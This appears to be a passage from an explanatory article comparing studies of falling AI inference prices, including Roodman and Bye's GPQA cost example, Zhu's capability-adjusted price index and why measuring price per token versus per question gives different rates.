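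Roodman and Bye's main example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. They put it at $0.30 per question on 31 January 2025, using a model they call o3, and at $0.0004 just under 18 months later, using GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold fall. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the example and also calls the first model o3.

The date is when OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model than o3. Zhu's price records also first include o3-mini in February 2025, so the example probably starts from that model. OpenAI didn't release o3 until April, so if the example does start from o3, the date is wrong and the price fell over about 15 months instead. Neither model is the o3-preview of December 2024, so the example can't show whether that system was unoptimised.

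The GPQA case is also exceptional. Its cost fell 725-fold in 18 months, compared with 47-fold at the average rate. The expected fall would be about 140-fold even if costs fell faster at newly reached scores, with the annual rate slowing steadily from 75 times to 4.7 times over two years.

Two readers of the summary raised broader objections. Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so m in the formula above can be negative, and some of the fall may come from investor subsidies rather than cheaper technology. Mira argued that finishing real work also requires retries, checking software and a person to approve the result, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

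### A slower fall in Zhu's index

Zhu's price index gives a much lower figure for the same market. Besides following individual models, Zhu estimated how the price per token changed when capability was held constant, using the regression

log p = α + βθ + δ_t + ε.

The price p is what a provider posts for a model in month t, and θ is the model's capability, which Zhu estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. β measures how much more a provider charges for a more capable model. The month effect δ_t tracks the price of a model of constant capability over time.

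Between January 2025 and July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 0.51 a year in logarithms. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but the models on sale also became more capable. At the going rate for capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year, which gives a net change of 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51. In this index, all of the progress came from better models at similar prices.

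Small new models drove much of the index's decline. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered in September. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing in either month. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026, though the estimate for those seven months is imprecise.

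The size of the fall depends on how Zhu measures capability. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could test behaved differently for newer models, as they would if test questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models nearly unchanged, but it reduced the annual fall from 59% to 32% in the version of the index that takes each capability estimate at face value. Leaks could exaggerate Epoch AI's figures too, because a small model trained on the questions can reach an old score very cheaply.

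### How both can be true

Among these studies, the annual fall in price is larger in those that track the cheapest way to reach a given score than in those that track the price of a single model.

| What the study follows | Annual fall | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price of the same model | 7% | Zhu |
| Average price paid per token | 17% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
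| Price per token at constant capability | 40% | Zhu |
| Price per token at constant capability, weighted by use | 71% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
| Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 92% | Roodman and Bye |

Zhu's 40% covers all models on sale, including expensive ones that few people would choose on value, while Epoch AI's 92% describes a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Weighting by use should move a figure like Zhu's towards Epoch AI's, because buyers tend to move to better-value models. The 71% in the table is consistent with this.

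Choosing the cheapest model doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, and it fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. Apart from differences in benchmarks and dates, the rest of the gap must come largely from one study measuring the price per token and the other the price per question. If the two studies had covered the same models and period, the number of tokens needed for a fixed score would have had to fall by a factor of six to eight each year to account for it. That is plausible, since in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score eight months later with just over a ninth of the tokens.

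Zhu's data can't support the claim, sometimes made, that the price of a completed task has stopped falling because newer models write so much more. In November, Zhu withdrew the price-per-task result that appeared in the August 2026 version of the paper. The current version's three estimates of the yearly change in the logarithm of that price are +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and none is distinguishable from zero.

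The main problem is that Artificial Analysis, the company that supplied the token counts, measured them only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply each count to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest way to reach some score. The paper acknowledges that Zhu's per-task series can therefore neither confirm nor contradict the 13-fold fall.

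Buyers can still spend more per task even as the cost of reaching any given score falls, because many of them move up to a better model instead of keeping the saving. Gundlach and colleagues make this point about benchmarks, where much of the recent progress required more expensive models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol and scores six points higher on the company's index of general ability. A customer who upgrades from Sol may therefore face a larger bill. But a customer who switches to Astra from Claude Fable 5.1 gets the same score at about 40% of the cost per task.
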